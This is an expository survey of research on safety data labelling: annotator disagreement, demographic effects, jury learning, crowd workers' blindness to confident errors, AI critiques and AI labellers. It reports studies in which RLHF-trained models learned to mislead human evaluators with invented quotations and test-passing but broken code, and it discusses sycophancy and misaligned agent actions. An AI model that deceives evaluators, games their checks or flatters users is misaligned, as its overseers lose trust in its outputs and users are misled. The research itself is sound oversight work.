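| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

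White men were the most distinctive group, mainly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Only their ratio remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Asian women agreed more with people outside their group than with one another, so a requester who hired one Asian woman could not assume that her labels matched the group's average.

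Agreement was low even within the groups that agreed most. The same was true in a second dataset, for which more than 4,000 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media posts were. In six of eight world regions, people agreed significantly more with others from their own region than with outsiders, but alpha within a region never exceeded 0.143.

The same is true of the conversation about the lynching tree, even though the gap there was unusually large. If a requester picks one Black and one white annotator at random, both or neither will call the conversation unsafe about 45% of the time. Another 11% of the time, only the white annotator will. Knowing an annotator's ethnicity helps predict their label, but not well enough to replace asking them.

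These studies could also have lost some real disagreement before the analysis began. Homan and colleagues report that disagreeing unusually often with others was one of the signs that led them to inspect an annotator's work and perhaps remove it. They reviewed each case by hand, but annotators with rare, sincere views would still have been flagged for those views.

### Inferring an annotator's policy from labels

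The obvious way to find out why annotators disagree is to ask them. That adds to their work, and people often cannot say accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead try to infer each annotator's implicit policy from the labels alone. They call the result an Annotator Policy Model and build it in three steps:

1. A language model reads a public safety dataset and lists the words and phrases that bear on safety. The researchers remove near-duplicates and merge related items, for example combining "bullets" and "gunpowder" into "ammunition". This gave them 483 concepts.
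2. Software marks which concepts appear in each text, about ten on average. The marks record only that a text mentions a weapon, for example, and not whether the mention is harmful.
3. For each annotator, a training procedure finds a simple rule that predicts the annotator's labels from the marks.

One kind of rule adds up points. For example, an annotator's rule might start at −3 and add 2 if the text mentions a weapon and 2 if it gives instructions. The predicted chance of an "unsafe" label is then 5% for a text with neither (1 / (1 + e³)), 27% for a text with only the weapon, and 73% for a text with both. The other kind of rule lists combinations of concepts, such as "a weapon and instructions", and treats a text as unsafe if it matches any of them. Every annotator's rule draws on the same set of concepts, so a requester can compare two annotators by checking which concepts matter to only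 one of them.

The researchers first tested the method on five AI labellers, all fairly old models such as GPT-4o. They report accuracy above 80%, but it ranged from 71% to 83% on texts about drugs and weapons, and from 74% to 80% on a second dataset. There, the combination rules caught only 48–62% of the texts that the AI labeller had flagged. Such rules can summarise a labeller's habits but would be poor replacements for it.

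A test with known answers was more convincing. The researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. As expected, drug-related concepts appeared only in the rules inferred from the first run, and weapon-related concepts only in those from the second. The researchers also had a model edit flagged texts to remove whatever violated the rule, then checked whether the labeller's verdict also changed. It usually did, although some edits only added a disclaimer that the text was fictional.

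Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to the people who had rated the 350 DICES conversations, using new concepts that described what the user and the chatbot did. They compared each person's rule with one learned from the experts' labels and found three patterns. Some annotators misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, even when the chatbot had replied safely. Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Some objected when the chatbot asked follow-up questions that invited the user to say more about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute the last two patterns to an ambiguous policy, which seems right because the experts accepted such replies but the instructions did not clearly cover them.

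If some groups misread the task instructions more often than others, part of what looks like a difference in values in DICES is a difference in how people understood the question. Oesterling and colleagues describe the data as coming from all 123 annotators, apparently including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, so careless labeling may have affected some of the rules.

Comparisons between demographic groups are harder to interpret. A rule for millennials flagged a conversation in which a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot responded warmly, then asked about Mount Everest. Older annotators were more likely to accept this. College-educated annotators flagged a suggestion of tea for a cough, which those with less education accepted. With only 350 conversations, a rule like this can depend on one or two of them. The method also identifies what people disagree about,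 but not why. The millennials may have cared more about misinformation or been stricter about changing the subject.

### Labels from the people targeted

The choice of annotators matters most for a classifier when they share a gap in their knowledge. If most annotators do not speak African American English and mistake a friendly greeting in it for an insult, more labels from the same people will not correct the mistake. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) credit a 2019 paper by Sap and colleagues with showing that ignorance of dialect and reclaimed slurs had led to racially biased hate speech detectors. Aroyo and colleagues cite later work by Halevy and others, who traced this bias from the labels into the classifiers and reduced it by adding a classifier specialised in the dialect.

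Annotators' attitudes also affect their labels. Homan and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Sap and colleagues had 641 people rate 15 posts and 173 people rate about 600 more. People's backgrounds and beliefs were related to whether they called anti-Black posts offensive, but less so to how they rated vulgar posts or posts in African American English. Annotators' views on racism are therefore especially important to requesters who want to detect it.

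Suvarna and colleagues compared toxicity ratings from people who belong to a targeted group with ratings from people who do not. They used 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and LGBTQ+ people, and made 4,302 longer versions with a machine-written comment before and after the post. On Prolific, 828 Americans, paid at least $16 an hour, rated how toxic the posts would be to the targeted group. Each post received three ratings from members of that group and three from non-members.

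Members and non-members gave different labels to 27.5% of the posts. Some of this disagreement is chance. If every annotator labeled 80% of posts correctly, two panels of three from the same population would still disagree on about 19%. But the differences were also systematic. For posts about women, Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people, non-members more often saw harm where members saw none, while for posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that members saw.

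The researchers then trained the same language model on different labels and tested how often it matched members' labels on 669 other posts.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% |
| Non-members | 72.3% |
| Members and non-members combined | 74.9% |
| Members | 75.2% |

Suvarna and colleagues conclude that combining the labels dilutes the members' signal, but the last two rows differ by only about two posts. The gap between members' and non-members' labels is larger, at about 19 posts, though training on non-members' labels still achieved nearly three-quarters of the possible improvement. The researchers also treated members' labels as correct, which premise 4 leaves open. Had they scored the models against non-members' labels, the order might have been different.

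Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar choice in *STAR* (2024) but found a different pattern. In 8,360 conversations, people tried to make a chatbot break a particular rule. When the attack concerned a demographic group, the annotators normally belonged to that group, but non-members also labeled some of these conversations for comparison. Members judged that the chatbot had broken the rule against hate speech in 50% of cases, and non-members in 41%. For the rule against stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

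Members were stricter than non-members in STAR but more lenient about most groups in ModelCitizens. STAR's annotators judged whether a chatbot had broken a written rule, while ModelCitizens' annotators judged whether a post was toxic. But the contrast still rules out a simple correction, such as lowering the classifier's threshold to make up for a shortage of annotators from minorities. The reasons STAR's annotators wrote down suggest that the two groups were looking for different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while non-members more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge something the user had said.

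Weidinger and colleagues give two arguments for letting group members judge. The first is that members know more about the insults aimed at them. This can be tested, and members' greater attention to indirect references supports it, although they were no better than non-members at provoking the chatbot into hateful replies. The second is that people who bear a harm have a better claim to define it. Measuring accuracy cannot establish this, and the argument does not settle who should judge when two groups are involved. If a post quotes scripture to condemn gay relationships, gay people may see the post as hostile to them, while believers may see a filter that removes it as hostile to their religion.

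STAR also tried to resolve disagreement by argument instead of voting. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If they were at least two points apart, a third annotator read both explanations and wrote a judgement. These arbitrators usually weighed both sides instead of picking one, and their reasons revealed questions the policy left open, such as whether a fictional story can promote a stereotype. But "probably broken" and "probably not broken" are only one point apart, so two annotators could reach opposite conclusions without triggering arbitration.

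### Four ways to use a split vote

Suppose 100 annotators read two posts about a group to which 20 of them belong. Four of the 20 members and 16 of the 80 others flag Post A. All 20 members flag Post B, and none of the others do.

| Method | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless | Harmless |
| Distribution of labels | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Prediction for each annotator | 20% of members, 20% of others | 100% of members, 0% of others |
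| Jury of 8 members and 4 others | About 2 votes of 12 | 8 votes of 12 |

Majority voting labels both posts harmless. The small panels that requesters normally use may not include anyone who objects. If 5% of annotators belong to the targeted group, a panel of five includes nobody from that group 77% of the time and has a majority from it about 0.1% of the time.

Keeping the distribution of labels records that a fifth of annotators objected. A developer can train a classifier to predict that share, as Wulczyn and colleagues did with Wikipedia comments, and decide later how large a share justifies removing a post. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Fornaciari and others that trains a model to predict both the distribution and the single label. But a share of 0.20 does not show whether the objections were scattered or came from one group objecting together, so a threshold low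 enough to remove Post B also removes Post A.

A classifier can distinguish between annotators by predicting each one's label separately. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe how Davani and others did this in 2022 using one shared network with a separate output for each annotator. Because most of the network is shared, the model can learn what insults look like from everyone's labels and use each person's own labels only to learn how that person differs. According to Aroyo and colleagues, this improved performance on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech.

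Once a model can predict how individual annotators would label an item, the developer can choose whose predicted votes to count. Gordon, Lam and others called this jury learning in a 2022 paper. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, such as eight members of the targeted group and four others, and the classifier returns the jury's predicted verdict. Under majority voting, whose views count depends on who was recruited, but jury learning lets the developer set this explicitly and change it without collecting new labels.

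However, the jurors are only predictions, and these will be least accurate for groups with few annotators. DICES has ten Indigenous annotators across both its parts, and STAR fell short of its recruitment goals for non-binary people and for Asian and Hispanic men. If such a group gets half the seats on a jury, half the votes are a model's predictions based on a handful of people. The method also requires the developer to store annotators' personal details alongside a model of their opinions, which workers who agreed to label comments may not expect.

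Oesterling and colleagues suggest a simpler way to protect minorities, by taking the rule learned from the majority and adding whatever each smaller group objects to. This would catch Post B, but it can only make a classifier stricter. In ModelCitizens, the more common problem for several groups was that outsiders flagged posts that members considered harmless, and adding the members' objections would not restore those posts. The method's concepts can count only towards harm, so it cannot represent the view of an annotator who accepts a reclaimed slur when the speaker is clearly a member of the group.

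### One policy or several

Some developers prefer to avoid these choices by writing one policy for every annotator to apply. One argument for this is that two people who post the same joke should get the same treatment, which is hard to ensure if the labels depend on who was working that day. Detailed guidelines greatly improved agreement in the prescriptive labelling experiment by Röttger and colleagues, so a single policy can largely achieve this consistency.

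A single written policy also makes a developer easier to hold accountable. The developer can show the rule to the teacher whose worksheet disappeared, and she can argue that it is a bad rule or that her worksheet does not break it. She can do little if she is told only that seven of twelve predicted jurors would have objected. A single policy is easier to enforce too, since a filter must either block a message or let it through. Weidinger and colleagues, who value disagreement and kept every annotator's rating, still wanted a ruling on each disputed conversation because red-teaming has to produce clear recommendations.

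Those who want to preserve disagreement among annotators reply that a single policy reflects its author's values, so enforcing it consistently applies one person's or company's view to everybody. That view may also be harder to see in a written policy than in a jury. If a developer publishes that eight of twelve jurors belong to the targeted group, critics can object to the number, but few will notice what a policy's author never considered. Prabhakaran and colleagues add that forcing a single answer pushes aside minority views, which may belong to the people the classifier is supposed to protect.

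Defenders of a single policy can accept much of this and say that it is a reason to consult more people before writing the policy, not to let annotators disagree afterwards. This reply is weak only where people could reasonably have different filters, as in their own feeds, where one person's stricter filter doesn't affect anyone else. Whether a chatbot should explain how to make a poison can't be left to each user's preference.

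Much of the conflict disappears if the developer separates finding out what people think from deciding what to enforce. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest collecting many ratings from a broad pool early in a project to learn which differences between people matter for the task, then using those findings to recruit a smaller pool. The developer could use the same early ratings to write the policy. If Black and white annotators disagree sharply about jokes that allude to lynching, the policy should cover such jokes, and its author should have to explain the choice. Later annotators could then apply the policy even if they disagree with it. The policy's author would still have to overrule some people, but would know who they were.

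### Varied and representative pools

A varied pool of annotators contains people of many kinds, but it is representative only if their proportions match those of some population. The American part of DICES is varied by design, with groups of nearly equal size. This is best for comparing groups, but it distorts estimates of what Americans think. For example, 48 Black and white annotators judged the conversation about the lynching tree, and 25 of them (52%) called it unsafe. If white annotators outnumbered Black annotators by five to one, roughly as in the US population, and opinion within each group stayed the same, the figure would be 42% and the majority label would change from unsafe to safe.

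The right figure depends on what the developer wants to know. The representative figure estimates how many users a reply would upset. To find out whether a reply would upset most people in a particular group, the developer needs a varied pool with enough people from that group, and may have to recruit far more of them than their share of the population. A pool can also be neither representative nor varied, like Anthropic's mostly white red team.

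Weighting the answers can correct the proportions of different groups, but only for traits the requester recorded. People who take labelling work may differ from others of the same age and ethnicity in income, politics or how much abuse they have already read. The requester also has to decide which population the labels should represent, such as a chatbot's users, the people it talks about or the citizens of the country where it operates.

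In *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) recruited bilingual annotators who live in the places the prompts concern. Their dataset has 6,448 prompts in eight languages for Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Each prompt combines a short text with a picture, and neither is objectionable alone. For example, "Should I gift this?" is paired with a photograph of a clock, but in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral. Three local annotators judge each sampled response from an AI model. They label safety and cultural appropriateness separately, so they can mark a response that recommends giving the clock as safe but culturally inappropriate.

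Agreement among annotators from the same country varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore, but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In South Korea it was above 0.9 for prompts in English and about 0.5 for prompts in Korean, but a vendor's annotators rated the English prompts, while nine of the paper's authors, eight of them graduate students, rated the Korean ones.

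Adjusting an automated judge with the local labels raised its accuracy by 4.7% on safety and 18.9% on cultural appropriateness, relative to its starting accuracy. But three local people are a small sample of a country. All eight annotators for Hindi and Tamil in India were Hindu, although religious insensitivity was a more prominent hazard in the Indian prompts than elsewhere. Singapore's annotators came from Malay and Tamil groups, and Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that the pool left out the country's Chinese population. If those annotators had all missed what was wrong with the clock, high agreement among them would not reveal it.

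## Behaviour that ordinary annotators misjudge

Premise 5 is that people without special training can recognise the behaviour, even in hard cases. Someone who speaks Chinese can see why a clock is a bad gift, but the same person may read a chatbot's confident, dangerously false account of how two drugs interact and label it harmless.

Behaviour can be "complex" because it is hard to define or because it is hard to recognise. Cruelty in a joke is hard to define, but most people recognise it when they hear it. A flaw in a computer program is easy to define as a wrong output for some input, but it can be very hard to find. Deception spread over a long record of an AI agent's actions may be hard both to define and to recognise. The usual argument for crowd labels is that people can judge what nobody can define. That argument applies to cruel jokes, but it gives no reason to expect a crowd to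 find flaws in programs.

Bai and colleagues were fairly open about this limit. They recommended choosing tasks that are as intuitive and familiar as possible, and thought methods other than human feedback might train for honesty more efficiently. They did not expect their workers to check many facts, which fits the workers' preference for answers with dead links.

### Confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how accurate people think it is. The researchers had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Workers on Prolific marked each answer for seven kinds of error and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows how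 many answers each group thought contained a factual error, excluding those where the model refused the task.

| Tone of the answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the rise in their column could be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large for that. Lack of time is a more plausible explanation than inattention. Workers earned 60p for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. They do seem to have paid attention, since workers in a related experiment noticed more than 97% of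 the time when an answer belonged to a different prompt. Harmful answers were too rare for the researchers to test whether tone affects labels of harm.

If people find confident errors convincing, a model trained to win their approval may learn to produce them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers from Upwork then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases.

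The researchers trained each model to earn a reward that imitated human approval, then compared how often evaluators accepted wrong answers before and after.

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general preference model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

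Training barely improved the models' accuracy. The question-answering models got better at inventing convincing quotations and statistics, and stopped contradicting themselves. The programming model wrote tangled programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of but failed others.

The result is weaker evidence about training than it first seemed. According to the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage. A model trained this way can earn more reward only by sounding persuasive. When the critics supplied the full passages, used a newer model and let it reason first, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only the setting in the table's second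 row, without human evaluators. Wen and colleagues told the critics that the missing information was deliberate, but their paper does not mention it.

The evaluators matter more to premise 5 than the training does, and this criticism does not affect how they answered. Even before the disputed training, experienced readers accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers. The evaluators used the full three minutes allowed, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read.

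Majority voting would make the 65.1% in the table worse, raising it to 72% with three independent evaluators.

### Manipulation, deception and flattery

Recent studies of manipulation and deception mostly report how much annotators agree, which is weak evidence of whether their labels are correct. The annotators also tend to be students or researchers, and ordinary crowd workers would presumably do no better.

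People find it easier to say that something is manipulative than to say how. In *CLAIM* (2025), four researchers labelled courtroom dialogues. On a sample of 100, kappa was 0.68 for whether a dialogue was manipulative, but alpha was only 0.41 for which of 11 techniques the speaker had used. They tried to keep only dialogues on which most of them agreed, so the dataset is probably easier to label than real courtroom speech. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.43 among five students who looked for manipulation in conversations. The students recognised anger and shaming fairly easily but struggled with denial and feigned innocence. That makes sense, because they could see anger in the words but couldn't tell whether innocence was feigned without knowing what the speaker had done.

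Annotators agree much more when they can see what the speaker knew, but crowd workers who label a chatbot's replies usually see only the replies. For *DECOR* (2026), two specialists in AI deception labelled 600 scenarios with access to the model's private reasoning as well as its reply. Kappa was above 0.80 in most subject areas, but 0.55 for replies about education. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a study of how people withhold or distort information in recorded conversations, reports a kappa of 0.78 between two graduate students. The students had the full file of evidence behind each label, so their agreement shows that others can reproduce the labels but doesn't show whether people could detect the manipulation from the recording alone.

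Scores are even less consistent than categories. In *CogManip* (2026), annotators scored 1,680 dialogues for manipulation. Some used a range from 0 to 120, while an AI judge's scores mostly fell between 20 and 40. After the researchers put all the scores on the same scale, the correlation between the human and AI scores was 0.46, so either set explains only about a fifth of the variation in the other. The researchers nevertheless take this as strong support for the judge.

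Sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear, is also difficult to judge, because people may enjoy it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people associated good qualities with one part of sycophancy, excitement about the user's ideas, but not with another, obsequiousness. People may also fail to notice a bias in their own favour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 7% of comments from people who had used a sycophantic AI described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for a less flattering AI. This is a weak test because it counts only people who happened to mention objectivity.

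People surveyed about what they want from AI mention truthfulness more than almost anything else, but *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites experiments in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic responses. A preference model trained on their choices would reward flattery even if every worker reported their preferences honestly.

### Records of what agents did

Developers increasingly need to judge what an AI agent did over many steps, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages. The easiest thing to judge is whether the agent finished its task. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students reviewed recordings of agents operating phones. Pairs of students agreed on success or failure 88.4% of the time. About half of the attempts succeeded, so chance agreement would be about 50%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.77.

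Annotators agree less when judging how an agent went wrong. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students who had worked on agent safety classified 50 unsafe records. They matched the reference labels 80–88% of the time on the resulting harm, but only 60–72% on the type of failure that caused it. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), annotators read conversations between agents and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether one agent had tried to persuade another. On the 53 conversations that two people read, they gave the same answer 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27, about the same as the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers.

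Annotators also find it hard to identify the step at which an agent went wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares such judgements with estimates of the agent's chance of success at each step. One annotator with a software background looked for the mistake in 30 failed attempts and 10 successful ones. The annotator avoided blaming the successful attempts, but most of the labels in the failed ones fell on steps where the agent's chances had already dropped or did not change. Claude Opus 5.5, a recent AI model, had the same weakness on this task. One annotator is not much evidence, but a monitor trained on labels like these would learn to recognise the aftermath of a mistake rather than the mistake itself.

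Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) took 8 to 12 minutes to check one record for made-up information, and they still barely agreed with an AI judge on the subtlest errors, such as faulty logic. At ten minutes each, five labels on 10,000 records would take about 8,300 hours and cost $100,000 at Prolific's recommended rate, before fees.

### Experts, time and sources

The obvious remedy is to hire people who know the subject and give them enough time. In authoritative answers, Hosking and colleagues found factual errors at about 11 times the rate their crowd workers did. However, the researchers used their own labels as the standard of comparison, so the experiment could not detect errors in those labels.

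*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested human reviewers on code with known bugs. Contractors for OpenAI planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and consult manuals. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each example, but caught far fewer of the planted bugs than AI models did. The researchers attributed this to short reviews, unfamiliarity with particular code libraries, and the difficulty of some bugs. A Python expert may not know the library used in the code, and a requester who hires by job title will not notice this.

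*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) also set no time limit. Annotators looked for flaws in summaries that other annotators had deliberately made misleading, and found the planted flaw only 27% of the time. Both experiments show that a requester cannot assume an unhurried annotator will find the problem. They don't show how much extra time helps, because neither compared long sessions with short ones.

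### Splitting the judgement

A requester can also replace one hard question with several easier ones. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), researchers split 558 records of agents using computers into single actions and removed empty steps such as waiting. Three annotators then labelled each of the remaining 2,264 actions as in line with the user's task or as one of three kinds of misaligned action. They agreed with a kappa of 0.84. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.79 for people who looked for 23 small signs of deception in a game's logs.

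These figures are high, but they don't prove that splitting improved accuracy, because neither team asked people to judge the same records whole. The annotators in *Inter-Agent Influence* also answered separate questions, but agreed poorly. Splitting probably helps when an annotator can settle each part by looking at it, as with a click on the wrong button, and is less likely to help when every part still requires guessing an agent's intention.

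Labelling each action separately also creates errors. If annotators wrongly flag 2% of harmless actions, and one flag is enough to mark a record as harmful, they will mark about a third of harmless 20-action records as harmful (1 − 0.98²⁰). Actions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. An agent may have good reason to open a file of customers' addresses and to email a supplier, but not to put the addresses in the email.

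Annotators may also let their judgement of one error affect their judgement of others. When Hosking and colleagues showed people an answer written for a different prompt, people correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although the instructions told them to judge each error separately. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their other judgements.

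### Critiques written by AI

A language model can point out possible faults for the annotator to check, which is easier than finding them unaided. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, annotators who saw up to eight machine-written criticisms of each summary found the flaw planted in it 45% of the time, compared with 27% without this help. The summary's writer considered about the same share of the annotators' criticisms valid in both cases, 71% with help and 73% without.

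False criticisms were a bigger problem with code. McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to review programs. Contractors who started from its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone, but they also reported more trivial or non-existent bugs. They reported fewer of these than CriticGPT did by itself, though they could delete only the false criticisms they recognised as false.

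CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated flawless. Where it flagged a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious. Without critiques, a second annotator gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Selection may explain part of this difference, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

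If a critique is too hard to judge, people can judge a critique of the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports an experiment with Chinese university entrance questions in mathematics. An AI model got 46% right, and people working alone did worse. People who judged critiques were right 53% of the time, and those who judged critiques of critiques were right 56% of the time, which is still far too low for reliable labels.

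Annotators' accuracy depends on what they see. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared nine forms of AI help for fact-checking. Workers from Prolific checked sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, and could search the web. Without AI help, 75.1% of their labels on 1,918 sentences matched those of more careful raters. The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences about which their AI fact-checker was least confident. Unaided workers labelled 69.3% of these correctly. Showing workers the AI's search results and the quotations it selected raised this to 73.3%, and no other form of help produced a significant improvement.

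When the AI's verdict was right, workers who saw the quotations but not the verdict were right 79.3% of the time, against 71.3% without the quotations. When the verdict was wrong, the quotations did not measurably reduce accuracy. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than people with no help when it was wrong, because they tended to trust it.

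When the researchers later returned to the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than working alone. Practice may help more than an assistant does, and a requester who keeps the same workers should check from time to time whether the assistant still helps.

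A shared critique can also make annotators' errors less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but if shared critiques do make ratings converge, agreement could rise without accuracy improving, as it does when workers copy the same model.

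### Testing a crowd before using it

A requester can check fairly cheaply whether premise 5 holds for a particular job by giving workers a sample with known answers under the same conditions as the real job.

1. **Find examples whose answers do not depend on a quick reading.** The requester can plant flaws, as OpenAI's contractors did, or use cases that specialists have investigated without a time limit. Planted bugs were harder to spot than the natural ones that OpenAI's annotators had already caught, so the sample should include both.
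2. **Include confident mistakes and plenty of harmless examples.** Otherwise the sample will not show whether workers trust a fluent falsehood or flag everything that looks odd.
3. **Keep the real conditions.** Workers should have the same instructions, pay, tools and time limit as in the actual job. Three minutes in the test must mean three minutes in the job.
4. **Count misses and false alarms separately.** *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) describes a qualification test in which annotators had to label at least 85 of 100 dialogues correctly, but a single pass mark like that hides which kind of error someone makes.

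With 100 harmful examples, the test gives a usable but rough estimate. If workers catch 70, the true rate is probably between 60% and 78%. The 30 they miss are worth reading one by one. The requester needs specialists or better evidence for the kinds of case that nearly everyone missed, and can leave the rest to the crowd.

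## AI labellers compared with crowd workers

If all five premises hold for some kind of behaviour, crowd labels would work for it, but a developer still needs a reason to prefer them to labels that are equally good and cheaper. The main alternative is an AI labeller, a language model that assigns labels in place of a person. Some crowd workers already use one without telling the requester. A developer who runs the model directly at least knows which model produced the labels and what instructions it received.

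### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot at Anthropic to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They replaced tens of thousands of such labels with about ten written principles, which they called a constitution. The training had two stages:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts that crowd workers had written to provoke it. It then wrote a critique of each answer under one of the principles and revised the answer, often several times under different principles. The researchers trained the model on the final versions.
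2. The retrained model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a model chose the better one under a principle. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices, mixed with human choices about helpfulness, and used it to train the chatbot further.

Crowd workers then compared the finished chatbots and preferred the new one to those trained on Anthropic's earlier human labels for harm. Some of the new chatbot's advantage probably came from a change in the standard. The earlier workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, while the later ones had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The change also illustrates a benefit of the method, because Anthropic could change its aim by rewriting a principle instead of collecting the labels again. Outsiders can also read ten principles, whereas nobody can work out the overall standard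 set by tens of thousands of labels.

### ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, asked ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers with Masters status to classify 6,183 tweets and news articles, using the same instructions they gave trained research assistants. ChatGPT's labels matched the assistants' about 25 percentage points more often than the workers' did. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price of a worker's label.

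Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time, or 97% with less randomness. Two assistants agreed 79% of the time, and two crowd workers 56%. However, running one model twice is more like asking one person twice than asking two people. Accuracy was measured only on texts that the assistants had agreed on, and none of the tasks involved judging whether a text was harmful. ChatGPT was right only 59% of the time on the simple question of whether a tweet from 2023 was about content moderation.

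That version of ChatGPT is long out of date and Mechanical Turk has closed, but a current comparison gives the same ranking. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 models and the three researchers, all PhD students, labelled 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most with each other, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the students' alpha fell to 0.28, and those models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers to label 20 of the texts from each task, and these workers agreed with the students less than the models did.

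Some features of the test may have favoured the models. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, helped write the instructions, and three students from one field may share interpretations that a careful outsider would not. The students had no joint training, so a professional team might have agreed more. The tasks covered topics such as taxes and negative campaigning, so the results show that models can apply a written definition to political text, but not that they can recognise harm.

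### How an AI labeller works

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, used AI labellers to build safety data in 12 languages, with Canadian French as a separate setting. They took these steps:

1. GPT-5 extracted specific safety rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI.
2. Language models wrote requests and responses that broke or obeyed each rule.
3. Five models from different companies each received an example and the relevant rule, and answered "safe", "unsafe" or "ambiguous".
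4. The researchers kept an example only if at least four of the five models agreed that it was safe or that it was unsafe.
5. They trained smaller classifiers on the labels, just as they could have done with human labels.

An AI labeller can also reason in writing before it answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues tested this on 438 comparisons between responses and found that it made their larger models significantly more accurate. The reasoning may also help a requester find where a policy is unclear. In BabelSafe, though, the labellers answered with only one word. GPT-5 wrote explanations afterwards and was told to treat the label as correct, so these explanations do not record how the labellers reached their verdicts.

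### Classifiers that read the policy

A classifier trained on fixed labels learns one version of a policy. If the developer later decides to allow slurs in history lessons, the old labels are wrong and the classifier needs retraining. A policy-reading classifier instead receives the policy with each text, so the developer can edit the policy and apply the change immediately.

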